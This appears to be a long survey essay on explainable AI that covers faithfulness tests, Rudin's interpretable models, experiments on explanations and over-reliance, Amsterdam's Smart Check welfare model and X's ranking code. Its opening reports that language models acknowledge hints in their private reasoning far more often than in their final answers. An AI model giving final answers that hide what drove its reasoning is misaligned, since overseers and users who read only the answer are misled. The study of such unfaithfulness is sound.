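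Which text people can read also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so an applicant who receives only the final answer would miss most of them.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason not to expect faithful self-explanations. A language model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answers, and it has no separate information about how that process worked. However, asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the explanation is not always added after the answer is settled.

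### Randomising the weights

Hints can test models that write, but many explanations are heat maps or lists of features. One test of a heat map is to replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and produce the map again. If the new map looks the same as the original, the original cannot have depended on what the classifier had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image classifiers, randomising one layer after another from the output backwards. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.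 Such a map would outline a spider's legs in a photograph whether or not the classifier had learned to recognise legs.

The language model described earlier would also fail, because it receives only the photograph and the label "spider", so the classifier's weights can affect its text only through the label.

Passing the test shows very little about whether an explanation is true of the model. A program that added up all the weights and printed the total would pass, since the total changes with the weights, but the total wouldn't explain the classifier's decisions.

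### Removing or altering the cited feature

If a classifier relied on the legs, changing the legs should affect its output, but the effect may not show in the label. The rule for spiders and beetles takes a majority vote, so changing only the spider's legs, eyes or wings lowers its score but leaves the label unchanged. Someone who changed one feature at a time and checked only the label would conclude that none of the three matters, although together they determine the label. The tester has to check the score as well, or change several features at once.

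With photographs, it is also unclear what should replace a deleted feature. If a tester covers an animal's legs with grey patches, the score may fall because the classifier was not trained on images of animals with grey patches, not because it relied on the legs.

Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took the training and test images, deleted the pixels that a method ranked as most important, and trained a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network had been trained on images with blank areas, a drop in its accuracy had to come from lost information. Several widely used methods were no better than ranking the pixels at random.

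This result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem, because the new network can learn to use different features. Suppose the original network relied on webs and the heat map correctly highlighted them. With the webs gone, the new network could learn to recognise legs and do just as well, so the test would count a faithful map as a failure.

Realistic alterations avoid both problems because they leave the network unchanged and put nothing strange in the picture except the feature in question. Vo and colleagues did this by adding extra legs, and Alzahrani and colleagues did it in *CounterCount* by changing one part of each image while trying to keep the lighting, background and viewpoint the same. If a classifier still cites eight legs for a spider that now has four, the explanation is false of the picture and the classifier did not get the number by counting. Making such pictures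 takes work because people have to check that the image generator changed nothing else.

Researchers have adapted the idea to explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test in which the model first answers a question with its explanation in the prompt, then edits the explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. In a new session, the model answers the question again with the edited explanation. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

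But a model that accepts any plausible text would pass this test every time, and Cai and colleagues found that many models tend to accept such text. The switch shows that the model follows an explanation it is given, but not that the original explanation described how it first reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues more generally that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations.

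### Comparing methods with one another

When nobody knows the true reason for a decision, another option is to check whether different explanation methods agree. In practice they often don't. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84 per cent said they had come across contradictory explanations in their daily work.

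Explanation methods can disagree even when the calculations contain no errors. For the spider rule discussed earlier, Shapley values for the score put legs first, while a counterfactual could leave the legs out altogether. The two methods answer different questions, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. Even methods that agree may be wrong, because they can share a mistake. For example, LIME and SHAP may both test the classifier on combinations of features that no real animal has.

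Leonelli points out that a single method can also give very different explanations for two almost identical inputs, even when the classifier makes the same prediction for both. Leonelli considers this worse than no explanation in institutions that must treat similar cases alike. The inconsistency may be an unavoidable result of approximating a complicated model with a simple one. In some cases, the different explanations could also be faithful to the model, since a classifier can make the same decision about two similar applicants for different reasons.

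Different tests of faithfulness also give different results on the same data, as Parcalabescu and Frank found in work that Young cites. Young used three methods to detect acknowledgements in the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Faithfulness rates from studies that used different detection methods are therefore hard to compare.

### What a list of scores cannot reveal

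Explanation methods can have limits even when they work exactly as intended. Suppose three classifiers each check whether an animal's legs, wings and eyes match a spider's. The first labels the animal "spider" only if all three match, the second if at least two match, and the third if at least one matches. For a spider compared with a beetle, the table shows each feature's Shapley value and how many features would have to change for the label to become "beetle".

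| Matches needed for "spider" | Shapley value of each feature | Changes needed for "beetle" |
|---|---|---|
| three | 1/3 | any one |
| two | 1/3 | any two |
| one | 1/3 | all three |

The Shapley values are the same because in each classifier exactly one switch changes the label, and each feature is equally likely to be in that position. The switch that changes the label is the third in the first classifier, the second in the next and the first in the last. Changing the legs would always change the label under the first classifier and never under the other two, but someone who sees only the three values can't tell which is the case.

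Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It covers any method of scoring features with two common properties. The scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output and a baseline, and the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties. For classifiers as flexible as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, including whether a larger value of a feature would raise or lower the output.

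The theorem proves that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every real classifier. There is also a simple alternative, which is to test the classifier directly. If a refused applicant wants to know whether one fewer missed payment would have meant approval, the lender can change that number, run the model again and report the result, without needing a score for each feature.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

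Cynthia Rudin thinks this effort is misplaced when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected cannot know whether theirs is one of those cases. Rudin would instead build a model that people can follow from the start, so that the model is its own explanation.

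The argument is strong against methods like LIME, which use a simple model to stand in for a complicated one, but weaker against counterfactuals. "With two missed payments instead of three, the lender would have approved the loan" is incomplete, since it gives little information about the rest of the model, but it can be exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Interpretable models don't guarantee good explanations either, because decision trees can contain redundant conditions.

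Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate when the data comes as a table of meaningful features, such as age or number of convictions. One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everybody else. This rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

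Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. When an outcome is hard to predict, many different models fit the data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for rearrest, where no known model is very accurate. The argument is weaker when a complicated model is nearly perfect, because far fewer alternatives can match it.

For images, the evidence is mixed. The concept bottleneck models described earlier lost some accuracy on photographs of birds but none on knee X-rays. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), which Rudin co-wrote, presents a different design. Its network compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities to choose a label. It might label an animal a spider because one region resembles a spider's legs in a training photograph. On bird photographs, its accuracy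 was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network without the comparison step.

However, the network measures similarity with its hidden units, so a person can see which two patches it matched but not why. Two patches that both show legs might match because of their colour or the web behind them. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that changes people barely notice, such as image compression, can alter what the network treats as similar. The explanation therefore reports a real step in the computation, but "because of these legs" may still be the wrong reason for the match.

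Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would mean measuring accuracy for each use instead of arguing about it in general, though the result would depend on how hard the organisation tried to build a good interpretable model.

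Leonelli accepts much of Rudin's criticism but argues that the choice no longer exists in many fields, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This is a good reply when the input is letters, medical notes or witness statements, since a short list of rules cannot process them. Even then, a language model can read the documents while a model that people can inspect makes the decision, as in Leonelli's own design for benefit claims. The reply does not apply to the lender in the earlier example, whose model takes two numbers from a form.

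## Do explanations help people to catch a classifier's mistakes?

A model that people can follow helps with oversight only if they notice when it is wrong. Miller expects explanations to help them notice, as in his example of the doctor and the rare disease. Researchers test this by giving people a model that makes some mistakes and comparing those who get an explanation with those who get only the model's output. People over-rely on a model when they accept a wrong output, and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. An explanation that merely makes the model more convincing will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so it won't help people catch mistakes.

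### Apartment prices with visible coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model.

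Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either all eight or only bathrooms and floor area, and the screen either showed or hid its coefficients (the weight it gave each feature), which made four versions. The researchers chose the coefficients and apartments so that all four versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the model looked on the screen.

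The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group with no model. After ten practice apartments, each participant worked through twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms there were, so it priced both apartments far too high.

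People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its output. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature model and hidden coefficients followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

To the researchers' surprise, people who could see the coefficients corrected the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, participants without a model made better estimates than those with one. On ordinary apartments, the group that saw all eight coefficients, and so had the most information, was the worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating prices.

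A second experiment, with 750 people, used prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were much the same.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why seeing a model's coefficients might make people worse at correcting its errors. One is information overload, where the numbers distract people from an apartment's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate of the price while their own guess of the model's output was still on the screen. People who saw the coefficients guessed the output accurately, so for apartments with odd layouts, the number on the screen was far too high. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the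 odd layout.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's prediction. If someone moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes on the trap apartments as well as everybody else did. That fits the overload account, because participants had already looked at each apartment before the coefficients could distract them. It also fits anchoring, because the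 number on the screen was now their own first estimate.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, distinguished between the two accounts. Participants no longer guessed the model's output, so they had no guess to anchor on. Both trap apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and one of them had only 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination. Without the message, people who could see the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who couldn't. The gap was roughly 0.35 standard deviations for each apartment, a fairly small effect. With the message, the difference was no longer significant.

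Overload is therefore the better explanation, although nobody measured where participants were looking, and a small gap may have remained for the tiny apartment. The coefficients probably drew participants' attention to the model and away from the apartment, where the clue to the mistake was. Memory is a less likely cause, because people can easily hold two coefficients in mind.

These experiments tested laypeople predicting a price, not experts checking a classification, and they covered only one kind of model and one kind of mistake. The researchers themselves found the mistake by reading the model's coefficients, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Transparency helped the researchers, who were trained and had time to study the model as a whole, but it hindered untrained participants who were judging one apartment after another.

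### Laypeople and a skin-cancer classifier

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) gives the clearest figures for a classifier. In the experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from a classifier that was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the classifier's label and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same label, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed.

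The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the classifier's help.

| Help | When the classifier was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In every row with an explanation, people's accuracy rose more when the classifier was right and fell more when it was wrong. They followed the classifier more, instead of using the explanations to tell correct labels from incorrect ones. Because the classifier was right five times out of six, this raised their overall accuracy.

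Compared with the label alone, the written explanation improved people's performance by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and reduced it by 6.5 points when the classifier was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a classifier that was right less than about 58 per cent of the time, they would do better with the label alone.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of help. The extra harm from written explanations of wrong labels was barely significant. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

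The written explanations relied more often on ambiguous signs than on signs absent from the photograph, which were rare. When the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, a real warning sign that some harmless moles also have. A layperson who checked the photograph would probably have agreed. When the classifier was right, people trusted the written explanations more than the heat maps or the similar photographs, and the preference was stronger when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Xu and colleagues suspect that their GPT-4V prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so more hesitant explanations might do less harm.

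### Do other experiments agree?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar result in an experiment comparing an AI's predictions alone with predictions explained by a language model. In all groups, people relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes. This ability was clearest among those who saw only the prediction. The explanations increased reliance, largely on trials where the AI was wrong, and did not meaningfully change people's accuracy. The analysis that separated right and wrong trials was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

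Earlier results are mixed. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reviews several of them. Lai and Tan found that heat maps over text slightly improved people's decisions, and that adding the AI's recommendation improved them further. Bansal and colleagues found that people did better with an AI's recommendations but that adding explanations didn't help further, and Zhang and colleagues also found no effect of explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that results vary because people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain, and accepting the AI's answer is often easier.

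*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence from a field experiment on screening proposals for innovations. It used mouse movements to measure how closely screeners engaged with the AI's advice. Those who engaged more with its recommendations to fail a proposal on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when the advice came with a written explanation. These overrides suggest real scrutiny, but they don't prove that the screeners caught more mistakes, because overriding the AI is an improvement only when the AI is wrong.

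*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge feedback from tutors, discusses an earlier experiment in which wrong pictures and wrong text together misled people especially badly. When the picture and the text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. This suggests that two explanations from separate sources could help people notice mistakes. For example, if the text cites a spider's eight legs but a heat map highlights the web, a reader has a reason to doubt the label even without knowing anything about spiders.

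### What expertise changes

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, in which they had to name the skin condition themselves. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The classifier raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for doctors who saw only the label (25.8 points) and smallest for those who also read a written explanation (17.7 points), though this difference was not significant.

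Wrong labels barely reduced the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. The doctors' low accuracy is a simpler explanation for part of this result. Doctors who are right in about one case in nine have few correct answers to lose, even if they always accept a wrong label. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for the role of expertise, because the students also found the task hard. The students were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the classifier was right, by about seven percentage points after adjustments.

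Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, ran a study closer to Miller's example. They showed 116 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a heat map. An entomologist, not a real classifier, supplied both. She deliberately made 21 of the labels wrong, and she highlighted the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it.

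The novices, mostly computing students, trusted this program and overestimated its accuracy, even though it was wrong more than half the time. People with at least a year of university courses in entomology were more sceptical, but their trust depended on the order of the photographs. Those who saw the correct labels first trusted the program less as mistakes appeared. Those who saw the mistakes first, one of whom called them "too scandalous", mostly stayed distrustful even when correct labels followed.

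Everybody in the study saw heat maps, so it can't show whether the maps caused the novices' trust. It does show that a good heat map is not enough for novices to catch mistakes. The maps highlighted the body parts an expert would check. But when the classifier labelled a metalmark butterfly as a brown argus, a novice looking at the right part of the wing still wouldn't know what a brown argus should look like there. Miller's reply about eight legs works because most people already know how many legs a spider has.

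None of these classifier experiments had people predict the classifier's label for a new image, which would show whether the explanations had taught them how it works. The apartment experiments are only a partial guide, because people can apply a price of $350,000 per bathroom to the next apartment, but a heat map of one butterfly gives them no rule for classifying the next one.

### Miller's proposal to give evidence for and against

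Results like these led Miller to change his approach. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always states an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives you an answer. Miller argues that ordinary explainable AI, including contrastive explanation, works like Bluster. "A spider rather than a beetle, because it has eight legs" gives a reason for the program's label. If the label is wrong, the explanation doesn't help the person find the right one.

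Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, behaves like Prudence. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the program might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing among them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, could ask about it. The program would list the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor could ask the same about the other two diagnoses and would make the final decision.

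The three-term rule for spiders and beetles labels an animal with eight eyes and no wings a spider even if it has only six legs. A justification of that label would include the eyes and the missing wings. A list of evidence for and against it would also include the six legs, the fact most likely to make a person doubt the label.

Miller's argument rests partly on research into how experts make decisions. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who stayed open to every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

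Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that come up rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more mental effort.

### Two tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, tested the proposal on 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 American houses were low, medium or high. Their program calculated a weight of evidence for each feature, which in its basic form is

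log [ P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | any other hypothesis) ]

Suppose 60 per cent of expensive houses have an excellent kitchen, compared with 20 per cent of other houses. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. This number is positive, so an excellent kitchen counts in favour of "high". A negative number would count against it.

One group saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, as Miller proposes. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. They scored decisions with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, so a lower score is better.

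| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence without recommendation | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People agreed much less with wrong predictions when they saw evidence on every option than when they saw a recommendation (effect size r = 0.45). The Brier score improved by less (r = 0.20), and people took no longer to decide.

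The benefit probably depends on the model being wrong so often. With explanations, people agreed with 20.6 percentage points fewer of its wrong predictions, but disagreed with 6.6 points more of its correct ones. If these differences stayed the same for a model that was right more than about 76 per cent of the time, people would lose more correct answers than they could gain.

People in the third group never saw the classifier's predictions, but their answers still matched just over half of the wrong ones. This is partly because the evidence itself can mislead. In a follow-up where participants explained their answers, all the evidence on one expensive house favoured "medium" and strong evidence counted against "high", so everybody chose "medium".

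Kornowicz's preregistered experiment gave a less favourable result. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and part-time work. They received a larger bonus for better estimates, up to £6. The model was a logistic regression, and the evidence for and against came from SHAP values. Answering 50 per cent every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the model alone scored 0.178.

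| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| The model's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, as Miller proposes | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the group using Miller's design had the lowest average, nearly half a standard deviation below the group shown only the model's probability. The experiment therefore shows no sign of a benefit and does not rule out some harm. The three groups that received evidence were significantly slower than the other two.

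Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues displayed some of the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's participants had to click to see it, and only 57 of the 91 did so in every round. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because people who saw all the evidence immediately did no better than those who saw only a probability. Kornowicz's model was also barely better than unaided participants, which left little room for improvement. It was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the sample (75 per cent), and based on the house-price experiment, we would expect almost no gain at that accuracy.

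Neither experiment tested the people Miller had in mind, experts making important decisions. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that lists evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin-cancer images, which would allow a test with doctors.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather consult, and only three chose Bluster. But people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that Miller reviews, some participants had to think more for themselves, for example by giving their own answer before they saw the recommendation. This slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked it least. Miller also cites work by Eiband and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading explanations that contained no useful information.

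If a regulator approves a lender's explanations because loan officers find them clear, it has learned little about whether the officers will notice a wrongful refusal. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how often people recover from the AI's errors as well as how much they trust it. To do this, the regulator could mix applications that the model is known to get wrong into the officers' ordinary work, then compare how many of these mistakes they catch with and without the explanations.

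A fluent explanation for a refusal could also mislead judges and regulators, most of whom know as little about credit models as the laypeople in the skin-image study knew about moles. But they can take more time than the participants had, and they can ask for more information. A court can require the lender to list the facts that counted in the applicant's favour as well as those that counted against. A regulator's analysts can study the model's weights before any dispute arises and work out which applicants it is likely to misjudge, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with bathrooms.

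Xu and colleagues also recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and a reviewer of loan refusals could do the same. The share of doctors who were right only when the classifier was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the written explanation first than when they made their own diagnosis first. Committing first therefore seems to protect independent judgement, though the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

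## What have real disclosures and court rulings shown?

Courts and regulators can only study what an organisation discloses. Amsterdam gave reporters almost everything about a model it had designed to be readable. The social network X has published a growing part of the code that ranks its posts. In 2025, the European Union's highest court ruled on what a credit-scoring company must tell a person who was refused a contract because of her score.

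### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began building Smart Check, a classifier to screen welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped that Smart Check would take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often about those it flagged.

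The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature. The model uses each curve to convert the applicant's value for that feature into a number, then adds the numbers up. This works like the lender's weighted sum in the earlier example, except that a feature's effect doesn't have to follow a straight line. For instance, a third address on file might raise the score a lot and a fourth hardly at all. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

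Amsterdam gave reporters the code and documentation for its welfare fraud model soon after they asked in early 2023, and later shared several versions of the model itself. The reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. But Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the code and documentation did not let them verify the city's analyses of bias. They needed data on real applicants, which the city could not legally give them. Instead, the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions for each group.

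Reading the curves could not have replaced those numbers. A flag is wrongful when an investigator finds that the application did not need investigating, and the model doesn't contain that finding. Comparing groups also requires each applicant's nationality, which Smart Check never received.

The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
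| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the opposite. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally.

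That choice had a drawback. The same figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones did not need investigating. If the city had brought the second row to exactly 15 per cent for both groups, the third row would be 15/53, or 28 per cent, for Dutch applicants and 15/40, or about 37 per cent, for the others. A non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would still be more likely to be flagged. As long as the groups differ in this way, a model that makes mistakes can't equalise both rows. Someone has to decide which row matters, because access to the model doesn't settle that question.

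The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

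To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases influenced training more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications. In tests on the earlier applications, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared.

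The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot.

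Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged different people. So although people could trace every decision the model made, its builders neither predicted nor understood its overall behaviour.

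Groot Wassink did not need that explanation to act. He told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. Figures on outcomes were enough to end the project, which counts against the claim that a forum must always understand the reasons for individual decisions before it can hold anyone to account. But those figures were not enough to fix the project, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing to try.

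Different groups learned about Smart Check at different times, and their power to act on it differed even more. In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, 15 people who include benefit recipients and their advocates. Their objections led the city to stop using age and reduce the number of features. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for the experiment to end, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued. The elected city council, which can demand an answer from the official responsible, learned about the project only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

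Residents could read the City of Amsterdam's entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. It lists the kinds of data the model used and the staff who would check its flags. In the entry, the city also claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and marks the algorithm as out of use, but it has left the claim in place without including the pilot's results. A resident who relied on the register would get the wrong idea of how the experiment ended.

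Access helped the reporters find that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that the reweighting had widened this gap. The city confirmed that its analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Outsiders could discover this only because they could choose the questions. In Rotterdam, officials told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run the code for testing whether their welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

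The arrangement still depended on trust. The city could have returned false numbers, although Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it did, and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. More worryingly, the city could not fully reproduce its earlier analysis. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some of the recalculated figures differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain.

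After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times.

### X's ranking code

The social network X decides which posts to show in a user's "For You" feed by predicting what the user would do with each one. Its model estimates the chance that they will like the post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on, and each of these estimates is the output of a classifier. X's program then combines them in a formula:

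score = Σ weight × P(action)

Actions such as liking have positive weights, and actions such as blocking have negative ones. Posts with the highest scores appear first.

When X, then called Twitter, first released ranking code in March 2023, its owner Elon Musk said outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes this promise. The release included the weights. For example, a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75 reposts.

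Knowing a weight in Twitter's published code was not enough to know its effect. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that this did not mean the posts reached two to four times as many people. With a higher score, a post is seen by more people early on, their reactions influence later predictions, and the final effect depends on the user and the post. Only the company could measure that effect, by running experiments on its users.

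In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and X released a new version that month. According to researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X withheld the trained model, any information about the training data and, "for security reasons", the weights. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, pointed out that the code could not reproduce the feed without the model it was meant to run. Users still began posting advice on how to reach more people, but John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said they could not possibly have derived it from the release.

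The system itself had also changed. The 2023 version used a neural network to predict what users would do, based on features that engineers had defined, so Lazzaroni's description of it as a fixed calculation from the numbers of likes, shares and replies is a little too simple. In the documentation for the new version, X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now learns what to show from the user's history of likes, replies and other actions. Thickstun argues that even X's own engineers therefore no longer understand the decisions, which have also moved out of public view.

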